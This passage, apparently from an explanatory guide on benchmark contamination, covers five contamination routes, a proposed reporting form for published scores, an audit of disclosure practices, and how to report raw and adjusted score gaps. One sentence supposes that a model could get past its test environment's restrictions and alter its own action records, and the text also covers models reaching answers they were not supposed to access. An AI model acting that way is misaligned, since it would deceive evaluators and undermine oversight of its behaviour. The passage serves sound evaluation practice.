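The acquired route exists only if a model can reach something besides its own weights during the test. An answer might be on the web, in a file within the test environment, or somewhere the model wasn't supposed to have access to. A multiple-choice test without tools or a network connection rules out this route, whether or not the questions are private. If a model can search the web, it can find public answers but not private ones, so successful searches widen the gap.

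For agents that need files and tools, the team should remove answers from the environment, restrict network access and read the records of the model's actions. The team also needs to monitor the model from outside the environment, because a model that gets past the restrictions might be able to alter its own records. The benchmark's makers cannot take these steps in advance, because they depend on how each test is run.

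Angulo and colleagues are therefore right about secrecy alone. But a well-designed comparison also uses new questions, original cases and controlled test conditions. Together, these can largely close four of the five routes for the private set, but the distributional route stays open however carefully the team works.

### What to report

Angulo and colleagues also propose a form to accompany each published score. It has four fields, which the study in the worked example could fill in as follows:

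- Results by subgroup: scores and intervals for the four domains, with a statement that none is conclusive alone.
- Test conditions: the software and its version, the limit on response length, the number of attempts at each question and how the team combined them.
- Contamination controls for the private set: direct, controlled; derivative, controlled if the writers invented their cases; temporal, not applicable; distributional, not controlled; acquired, not applicable, because the models had no tools.
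- Regeneration: whether others can produce new questions by the same method, with the writers' instructions and the planned release date.

"Unknown" is a valid entry, but it should come with a reason, because some unknowns are avoidable. People outside a company usually can't verify what was in its training data, but a team can test altered questions. For the public set, the direct route is unknown before the study and may remain unknown after it, even if the gap is large.

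Few publications give this much information. An audit that applied the form's categories to 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations found that 13% fully described the test conditions and none addressed all five routes. The two outside coders often disagreed (median kappa 0.21), partly because some kinds of disclosure were rare. They had particular trouble deciding when the acquired route applied. Angulo and colleagues have since written stricter rules but have not tested them.

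The form records safeguards but not the size of any inflation, so the study also has to report the raw and adjusted gaps with their intervals, every reference model's two scores, the human solve rates for both sets, and the smallest gap it could reliably detect. It should also give the number of refusals, unfinished responses and discarded questions in each set. Readers who distrust the reference model can then ignore the adjustment, and those who suspect the answer key can work out how much of each gap errors could explain. In the worked example, if no model ever gave the wrong answer listed in a key, about 61 errors in the private key and none in the public one would explain the whole raw gap of 9 points. They would explain only about 1.5 points of the adjusted gap, because they lower the reference model's score too.
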